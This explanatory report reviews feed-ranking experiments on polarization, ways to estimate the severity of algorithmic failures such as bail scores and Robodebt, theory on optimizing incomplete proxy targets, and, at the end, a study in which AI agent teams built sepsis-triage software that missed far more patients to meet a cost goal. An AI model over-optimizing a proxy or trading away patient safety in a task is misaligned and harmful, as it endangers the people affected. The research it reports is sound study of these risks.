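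### Three ways to change a feed

A platform can run experiments on its own feed. Meta, for example, can change a feed on phones as well as computers, withhold a whole category of posts and record every view. Outsiders need Meta's permission and data to run such experiments, so the company has a large say in which questions get answered.

Researchers can also pay users to change a setting. X lets anyone switch between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed, so researchers do not need the company's help. This method tests the real ranker on real accounts, but it cannot test a feed that X does not offer or isolate the part of the ranker that caused an effect. Researchers also have to rely mostly on participants' own reports that they kept to the setting.

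A browser extension gives researchers more control over the content. It intercepts the platform's posts before the user sees them and sends them to the researchers' server, which reorders them. Researchers can therefore test rankers that no platform has built. However, the extensions used so far work only in desktop browsers and can reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. They also slow the page down, so the control group needs the same delay. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the trial of five rankers by Stray and colleagues, the server delayed every feed by half a second, including those it left unchanged.

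### The 2020 election studies

The largest experiments date from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta and outside academics changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months.

In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Users given the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from politically moderate friends.

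The researchers had predicted that newest-first feeds would reduce polarization, but they found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people with newest-first feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so for some of them the experiment partly replaced Meta's ranking algorithm with another company's.

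In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In a trial of 23,377 Facebook users, they pushed down everything in the treatment group's feeds from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of posts from these sources fell to 36 percent, compared with 54 percent in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and only a little went to posts from the other side.

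Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, did not detectably change. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have partly offset the reduction in those posts.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. Iyer describes one that hid all reshared posts. This reduced the political news people saw and may have left them knowing less about current events, but it did not significantly change polarization. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that having people leave a platform for the six weeks before the vote had little or no effect on their negative opinions of the opposing party.

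One likely reason is that Facebook feeds contain little politics. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median US user saw. Three months may also be too short to change anyone's feelings, and a presidential election may be a hard time to do it, since people hear about the election everywhere.

#### Meta's part in the research

University College Dublin, where one of the project's critics works, points out that Meta funded the newest-first study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. Nyhan and colleagues state that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block publication and did not pay the academics. Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as saying that the studies were rigorous but that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

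Wagner also warned that the first four papers would get the most attention even if later ones found larger effects, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. So far the later papers have not changed the overall findings much. Besides the study of people who left the platforms, Stray and colleagues cite one that removed political ads and also found no effect on polarization.

#### The emergency measures

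A more serious objection is that Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the feed of the control group, which was supposed to represent normal Facebook, and the paper on newest-first feeds did not report them.

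Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 41 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter:

| Untrustworthy posts per 1,000 (invented scale) | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
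|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 100 | 59 | 41% lower |
| If the ranked feed had not had a 24% cut | 100 | 78 | 22% lower |

This probably overstates the correction. The experiment began nearly six weeks before election day, while the drop came afterwards. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election falsehoods could have affected their estimate. Still, the ranked feed that appeared to limit misinformation so well was not the one Facebook normally showed its users.

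Because Meta assigned people at random, the finding on attitudes still holds, but only as a comparison between a newest-first feed and an unusually cautious ranked one. Switching from the ordinary ranked feed to a newest-first one might have reduced polarization more. This objection applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency measures applied to both.

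*Science*, where the original study appeared, published the critique in 2024 with an editorial and a letter from the original team, Courthouse News reported. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their software, so a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

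### Switching X's ranker on and off

The Meta experiments only removed features from people who already had a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the newest-first feed and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three quarters had already been using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen newest-first.

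Switching the ranker on moved people to the right on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Three of the individual measures show the pattern:

| | Newest-first users who stayed | Newest-first users switched to ranked | Ranked users who stayed | Ranked users switched to newest-first |
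|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The size of the effect of switching on is uncertain because it was measured in only about 1,200 people. The test of switching off found no effect among about 3,800 people, so a small sample is not a good explanation for that result.

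Neither switch affected affective polarization or which party people identified with, perhaps because feelings about parties are harder to move than views on a recent event. The index would also detect every user moving slightly to the right, while a measure of affective polarization might not, because each user's gap in warmth between the parties could stay the same.

#### Why the effect might last

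Gauthier and colleagues think the ranker changes whom people follow. They recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the newest-first feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one, while the liberal share differed less, at 32 and 33 percent. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, which made up 11 percent of it, compared with 27 percent of the newest-first feed.

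Turning off a ranked feed doesn't remove its influence on which accounts a user follows. Suppose a woman who has always used the newest-first feed switches to the ranked one, and it shows her a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes his posts and follows him. When she switches back, she still sees his posts, because the newest-first feed shows everything from the accounts she follows.

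The data fit this account. People who switched the ranker on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off did not unfollow the accounts they already followed. At the end of the study, the researchers also checked each person's newest-first feed. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on newest-first throughout.

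The account could also explain the Meta results, since people who left the ranked feed in 2020 had already spent years choosing friends and Pages with a ranker's help. But it is not proven, because the check on newest-first feeds used a small subset of participants. The study also compared people who had sought out the newest-first feed with people who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but people who want more control over their feed might react differently to a ranker. A better test would switch the ranker on for a random group, switch it off again and survey them months later.

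The conservative tilt was measured on one platform, X, in 2023, and X has since replaced that ranker. The shift in views seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole ranker on or off changes many things at once. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw on X. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some people and added more for others, with a separate control group for each.

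People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Both confidence intervals run from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees, so the true effects could be tiny or twice as large as estimated. Feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

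The size of the changes is harder to explain. Participants saw about 17 hostile posts a day before the trial. The extension removed about 15 of these for one group and added only about four for the other, yet the effects were similar in size. Perhaps the first few hostile posts in a session have most of the effect, or the added posts, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds, were worse than what people normally saw. The margins of error are also wide enough that the similarity could be due to chance.

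The hostile posts also affected mood. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of them reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported 5 points more. Neither change was detectable in a survey the day after the trial. The effect on feelings towards the other party was still present then, but nobody knows how long it lasted after that.

Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

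### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the longest of these trials. Stray and colleagues followed 9,386 users from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that could change their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds together. Each person had either normal feeds or feeds ordered by one of five alternative rankers. Four of the rankers promoted news, cross-party approval or constructive language. The fifth, Challenging Stereotypes, replaced the most political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal figure takes a position people associate with conservatives.

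Across all five rankers, the researchers' index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer part of it fell by 1.5 degrees. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees. The 2.1-degree change in Piccardi's study was entirely in warmth towards the other party.

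The effects on time were small and depended on the platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 22 seconds less |
| Reddit | 12 seconds less |
| X | 19 seconds more |

If a platform's ranker already maximized the time users spend there, any change to the ranker should reduce that time. The rise in time spent on X suggests that its ranker did not, and that X could have changed it without losing users' time, whereas Facebook would have lost a little.

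People also reported slightly worse experiences, such as seeing something that affected them badly or learning fewer useful things. Challenging Stereotypes and the ranker that added news accounted for most of this. The news ranker also had one of the two largest effects on polarization, at 0.044 standard deviations. Political news can be unpleasant to read, and the added posts came from accounts users had not chosen to follow.

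The other ranker with a significant effect promoted constructive language and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' experiences. That makes it the most promising of the five, though the trial was too small to show that it beat the version that only promoted constructive language.

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the ranker that added news did not make people better at telling real headlines from altered ones.

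One reason for caution about the main result is that the team tested ten primary outcomes, all registered in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, ten tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time. However, the estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarization. A second reason for caution is that many people dropped out. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

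### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Users | Length | Effect on feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranker off | About 44,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | One third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranker on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected |
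| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1,256 | 10 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 cooler towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new rankers | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Nyhan's team ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, while Stray's team found an effect of 0.027. Nyhan's team therefore could not rule out that cutting like-minded posts had four times the effect of Stray's rankers.

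Detecting effects this small takes a very large trial, or good information about how people felt beforehand. For an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after the trial, and the 15.7 again corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Without earlier answers, an effect of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people in each group and an effect of 0.03 about 17,400. Feelings about parties change slowly, so using earlier answers greatly reduces the number of people needed. With a correlation of 0.9, an effect of 0.03 requires about 3,300 in each group. Stray's team used earlier answers, but the effects it measured were still near the smallest its sample could detect.

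The platforms also differ in how much politics they carry. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 and 32 percent of what Piccardi's participants saw on X. The X figure is higher partly because the team recruited only people with at least some politics in their feeds. Moving political posts around has a larger effect in a feed that contains many of them.

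Nyhan's team chose to reduce exposure to like-minded sources because increasing it seemed harder to justify ethically. That is a good reason, but it meant the Meta studies could show only whether removing something helps. If a ranker affects users early, by shaping whom they follow, an experiment that removes it later will miss much of the effect.

The choice of what to remove may matter even more. Removing posts from like-minded friends mostly removes posts about families or hobbies, and switching to a newest-first feed adds political content while reducing incivility. A broad change can have an average effect near zero if its helpful and harmful parts offset each other. Piccardi's extension targeted only the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility.

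The extensions changed feeds only on computers. Stray's team recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop, so someone at that minimum still saw unaltered feeds for the other 70 percent. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, a measured effect of 0.027 for such a person would correspond to about 0.09 if all their feeds were changed. Piccardi's team told participants to use X only in the browser, which may help explain why it found an effect in a week.

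### What individual trials miss

All five experiments changed the feeds of a tiny, scattered fraction of each platform's users. Their friends' feeds stayed the same, and so did the posts those friends wrote and shared. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people who saw less hostility might share less of it, and their friends would then see less too.

Effects that spread from one user to another can be large. In a 2010 trial covering 61 million Facebook users, researchers randomly chose which users saw a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a friend had received it. A study of the recipients alone would have missed more than four fifths of the effect. However, the influence passed only between close friends. Dislike of a political party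 may also spread differently from voting, which people encourage each other to do.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Call the direct effect of a new ranker d, and suppose that whenever everyone's hostility falls by one unit, the posts they share become milder and each person's hostility falls by a further m units. The effects then add up:

Total effect = d + md + m²d + … = d / (1 − m)

A trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals measures only the direct effect on each person, d. Changing the feed for everyone could also affect each person through changes in the people around them. If each person picks up a fraction m of the average change in others, the total effect is d/(1 − m). With d at 0.03, the total would be 0.06 if m is 0.5 and 0.15 if m is 0.8. Nobody has measured m for hostility in a feed, and it could be close to zero.

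People who post also respond to how a feed ranks their posts. A politician with two million followers would not notice if a few hundred of them saw his insults lower in their feeds during a test, so he would have no reason to change his style. If the platform demoted insults for everyone, his audience would shrink until he changed it. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to strengthen the benefits of their rankers.

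A ranker that favors compassionate posts could become less effective after launch. People who post might learn which phrases the software counts as compassionate and add them to the same attacks, just as they learned to write posts that draw replies. A six-month trial cannot reveal this because it ends before anyone has a reason to cheat, so the ranker that does best in the trial may not be the best one a year after its launch.

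Platforms could measure some of these effects by changing the feed for whole communities, such as everyone in certain cities, and comparing them with similar places. Only the platform could run this experiment. It would capture influence between friends who live near each other, but not the behaviour of authors with national audiences. It would also need far more users than an experiment that picks individuals at random, because people in the same city share news and friends, so each person adds less independent evidence.

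### How much a small average matters

These results may mean that feeds have little effect on how Americans feel about the other party. A change of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale is too small for most people to notice in themselves. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-term trend, in which the gap between the parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rankers reversed about two and a half years of widening. But much of that widening came before anyone had a ranked feed, so that part must have other causes. Leaving Facebook and Instagram for six weeks in 2020 did not detectably improve people's feelings about the other party.

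It is also uncertain whether affective polarization causes the harm people fear. Some researchers link it to intolerance and political violence, while others find little connection between disliking the other party and opposing democratic rules. In Stray's trial, polarization fell but support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

The other reading is that the rankers' effect could matter because so many people use these platforms for so long. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that a short exercise designed to reduce polarization lowers it by 5.4 degrees on average. That is more than three times the effect of Stray and colleagues' rankers, but an exercise reaches only the people who take part, and its effect may fade. A platform can apply a ranker to all its users and leave it on.

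An average can also hide very unequal effects. A fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone changed by that amount, or that 5 percent of people changed by 30 degrees and the rest did not change. Nyhan's and Piccardi's teams found no significant differences between the groups they compared, such as supporters of each party. But neither team could identify a small minority of unusually susceptible people if they did not differ from other users in party, age or habits.

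Even a change that was the same for everyone would matter more at the extremes. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and the people to worry about are the 2.3 percent who are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.03 standard deviations, about 7 percent of this group would drop below that threshold. Among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, that would be roughly 360,000 people.

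The estimated effect can be too small to explain the country's polarization but large enough to justify choosing one ranker over another, particularly if users spend only a few seconds less on the platform with the better one. These trials can't detect whether the extreme group would shrink. A sample of 9,386 people would include about 210 from that group, and the new ranker would move about 15 of them below the cutoff.

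## Estimating how severe a failure can become

A 2 percent error rate could mean that 20 people in every thousand see an unwanted post, or that 20 in every thousand go to jail. Severity is easier to estimate in parts:

- how many people the system handles
- the share of them it gets wrong
- the loss from each error
- how long the fault lasts before someone notices and corrects it
- how much of the loss a correction can reverse
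- whether errors happen together or separately

The first four multiply:

Harm before correction = people per year × error rate × loss per error × years until correction

Suppose a state scores 50,000 defendants a year, and a software update makes the advice too harsh for 2 percent of them, or 1,000 people a year. If judges jail one in ten of those people because of the advice, that is 100 people a year, or 300 if nobody corrects the fault for three years. If the advice took effect automatically, without a judge, 3,000 people would be jailed over the same three years.

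The table fills in the parts for this invented fault and for the failure of Facebook's demotions in 2021.

| | Bail score with a faulty update | Facebook's failed demotions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 defendants a year | Part of an audience of more than 2 billion |
| Errors | 2% get advice that is too harsh | Up to 30% more views of misinformation |
| Loss per error | Time in jail, for those a judge detains | Unknown, probably tiny for most views |
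| Time until correction | 3 years | About 5 months after engineers noticed |
| Reversibility | A new score cannot give back time in jail | A repaired ranker cannot undo past views |
| Errors together? | Yes, in every court in the state | Yes, worldwide |

A system's risk also depends on whether people can avoid the system, according to *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022). A Facebook user can switch to the newest-first feed, but a defendant has no similar choice.

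Converting both columns into one unit would add little except false precision. Saeri, Graham and colleagues needed a common scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) because they asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of risk. Their top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those thresholds were equivalent, a life would be worth $100,000, while US regulators typically use figures above $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. A state deciding whether to keep a bail score doesn't need to compare its harm with Facebook's, so it can count jail time and convictions directly.

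### What a wrongful detention costs

Researchers can estimate the harm detention causes by comparing strict and lenient judges, as in the New York bail study. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, found that the magistrate strictest on shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to detain a person charged with it than the most lenient magistrate was. From such differences, she estimated that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50 percent. Almost all the increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or diverted from prosecution, or had their charges dropped. She also found that detention added 140 days to the average sentence.

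Other studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) describes a study of more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, which found that release lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points. Labrecque (2025) and co-authors used a different method in three jail systems and found that a week or more in jail raised the odds of conviction by 36 percent. If half of released defendants are convicted, that is a rise of about 8 percentage points.

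The studies differ on how detention affects later behaviour. Labrecque's team found that it raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50 percent, which would turn a 30 percent risk into 39 percent. The Philadelphia and Miami research found no net effect on future crime. The studies measured different outcomes, and detention may prevent some crimes while people are in jail but make others more likely afterwards. If Labrecque's team is right, detaining someone because of a false positive can help cause the outcome the score predicted.

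Detention may also reduce people's chances of having a job. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that detention lowered employment by 9.4 percentage points three to four years after the bail hearing, when only 38 percent of detained defendants had work. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2.

The estimated loss is $1,450 a year, made up of $948 in earnings and the rest in unemployment and tax benefits. If the proportional loss lasts for a whole working life, the total is about $29,000 in today's money. That is a rough figure, because the yearly earnings estimate is too noisy to rule out zero effect.

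These estimates apply only to defendants about whom judges disagree, roughly 13 percent of the total in Philadelphia and Miami. Dobbie and Yang warn against applying them to everyone a large reform would release. This is less of a problem when evaluating a bail score, because a score is most likely to change the decision in these borderline cases.

In the invented state, jailing 100 extra people a year would lead to about 7 to 14 extra convictions. About nine fewer of those people would have jobs a few years later, and together they would lose about $2.9 million in lifetime income. Some of the 100 might have been arrested again if released, so the state would have to weigh those prevented arrests against the losses.

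The loss also grows with time in jail, which nobody can give back. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a review of detention requests in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. In 37 percent of the cases where judges granted the request, prosecutors later dropped the charges. Those defendants had spent a median of 120 days in jail by then. Dropped charges don't prove that a defendant was harmless, since a witness may have refused to testify.

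### One flaw in every court

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the harm current AI can do is limited by how much power people give it. They expect more accidents as AI takes on broader roles, because operators find it harder to understand how the parts interact. Severity might grow with task scope for several separate reasons, which don't apply equally to courts and news feeds.

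The same fault harms more people in a more widely used system. A fault that harms one person in a million would harm about one defendant a year among those assessed in the United States, and about 2,000 Facebook users. But if the defendant loses four months and each user loses a minute, the harm to the defendant is more serious than the harm to all the users combined.

A shared system also makes errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 courts each write their own scoring rule, and each rule independently has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. On average, 100 courts will have a flawed rule, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the chance of more than 130 is about one in a thousand. If all the courts share one rule with the same 10 percent chance of a flaw, the average is still 100, but either no courts or all 1,000 are affected, and the standard deviation is 300.

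Most real systems are somewhere between these extremes. If n courts each have a chance p of a flaw, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

| Correlation between courts | Average number flawed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 (one shared rule) | 100 | 300 |

Even a weak correlation between courts' errors makes a large difference when there are many courts. A mistake in the PSA's points would affect every court that uses it, while a badly chosen cutoff in a local table would affect only one county.

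"Algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, can remove a person's second chance. Someone wrongly rejected by one lender can usually try another, but that doesn't help if both use the same score. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that people often have no alternative to a government decision.

Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office shows how severe a failure can become. According to the same chapter, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over 20 years on the basis of the software's figures. A court hearing a single case could conclude that the postmaster was dishonest because it didn't see the pattern across cases that pointed to the software.

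However, wide use also gives people more chances to find a flaw. Suppose each flawed court wrongly scores 10 people a month, and one in 1,000 of those people exposes the problem. A court with its own flawed rule would wrongly score about 1,000 people over about 100 months before someone exposed it. Together, 100 such courts would wrongly score about 100,000 people. A flaw shared by 1,000 courts would produce 10,000 wrong scores a month, so someone would probably expose it within days.

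If repairs then took six months, the shared flaw would affect about 60,000 people. Since the shared rule has only a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the average number affected is about 6,000. Sharing a rule could therefore reduce the average harm, even though a flaw would hurt many more people at once. But this depends on somebody acting when the flaw is discovered, and an organisation that has relied on one system everywhere has more to lose by admitting that the system is wrong.

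### Systems that change their own data

A prediction can change the facts that later predictions depend on. Researchers call this performative prediction, and it can turn one mistake into several.

Suppose a 30-year-old man with no record has the lowest PSA score for new arrests, a 1. A judge wrongly jails him, and he pleads guilty to a misdemeanour and receives a 14-day sentence. If police arrest him again, the conviction and the sentence add three points to his raw total, which raises his score from 1 to 3. In the PSA's original data, 23 percent of people with a score of 3 had a new arrest, compared with 10 percent of people with a 1.

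A minority of wrongly jailed people are probably arrested again later with a score that the first mistake helped to raise. If detention causes 7 to 14 extra convictions per 100 people, and police later arrest half of those convicted, this happens to four to seven people per 100. The feedback loop would be stronger if a court regularly rebuilt its tool from recent records. The PSA's points are fixed, so a wrongful conviction raises that person's score without changing how the tool scores anyone else.

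A feed can update its ranking from a user's clicks many times a day. Suppose a user likes football and gardening equally and clicks on 10 percent of the posts about each. By chance, the ranker starts by showing 60 football posts and 40 gardening posts, and records six clicks on football and four on gardening. If it allocates each new batch of 100 posts in proportion to the squares of the latest click counts, it will show 69 football posts in the next batch, 84 in the second and 96 in the third. That leaves only four gardening posts for a user who likes both topics equally.

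Better design can prevent a runaway loop, even in a system with wide scope. A ranker that divided clicks by views would get 10 percent for both topics, so it would not favour football. Feedback is therefore a reason to examine how a system learns.

### Pushing harder on an incomplete target

A proxy target can work well at first and become harmful when a system pursues it too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot acts on a proxy target that leaves at least one of them out. They assume that:

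- the person's utility (overall satisfaction) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises
- resources are limited, and every increase in an attribute uses up more of them
- each attribute has a minimum value
- the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes
- the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible, or rises without limit if there is no maximum

The result then depends on the set of achievable states in which utility is at least some level u. If that set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided that a left-out attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this outcome is not guaranteed.

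Compactness roughly means that no amount of one good thing can make up for endless losses of another. If one extra unit of advertising revenue always compensated for one lost unit of community well-being, the robot could keep trading well-being for revenue forever without making the person worse off.

Once the robot has reached the best proxy score possible with utility at u or above, it can still reduce a left-out attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score further. The highest proxy scores therefore always lie outside the acceptable set.

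Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values in this table are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
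|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting value, while the proxy keeps improving. A company that tracked only the proxy would not notice the fall in utility.

The loss in this example is modest, however. Diversity and well-being stop falling at zero, because negative values would also use up resources under the sum-of-squares rule. The rule therefore breaks the assumption that resource use rises with every attribute. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can keep falling.

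A very small flaw in the target can also cause severe failure in some settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. The agent stays in that state permanently, because reaching the goal would mean a long wait before it could earn more reward. The case proves that severe failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

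In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, highly capable pursuit of the goal leads to catastrophe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results. They acknowledge that most known examples of AI systems exploiting a flawed target have been benign.

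This is a reason to worry about feed rankers, which are optimized for a target, but real rankers fall short of the theorem's limit. They can only reorder posts that people have written, and the trial by Stray and colleagues suggested that X had not even maximized time spent. Companies also revise their targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep producing gains for the person. A bail score only predicts, and jailing someone does not increase any quantity the score is meant to maximize, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a more accurate score to do more damage.

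### When nobody checks the answer

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The software, which used no machine learning, divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

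Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year and assume she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. If that income would have disqualified her, the software would calculate a debt of A$6,500 when she owed nothing. It would be right about someone with steady earnings all year, so the mistakes fell mainly on people with irregular work.

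Before Robodebt, officials also compared tax and welfare records, but staff normally investigated a mismatch, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. Removing the staff check made errors more common and let the government send as many as 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases it had previously handled in a year.

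Officials had legal advice in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without a change in the law, and newspapers were reporting false debts by early 2017, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019. The next year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, though refunds could reverse only the financial harm. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

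Removing a human decision can also reduce harm. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail to pay. Total hours in detention fell by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Errors in the two automatic rules had different consequences. Kentucky's rule released someone who might miss a hearing, in which case a court could issue a warrant. Robodebt demanded money from someone who might not owe it and might be unable to prove that they didn't. A reviewer deciding whether a system needs a human check should therefore consider its default action as well as its error rate.

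### Agents that divide the work

Newer AI systems can take on much wider tasks than scoring defendants or ranking posts. An AI agent is a language model that carries out work itself, for example by writing and running software, and several agents can work as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same model from Anthropic's Claude family.

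In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

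The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, so the software missed roughly 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

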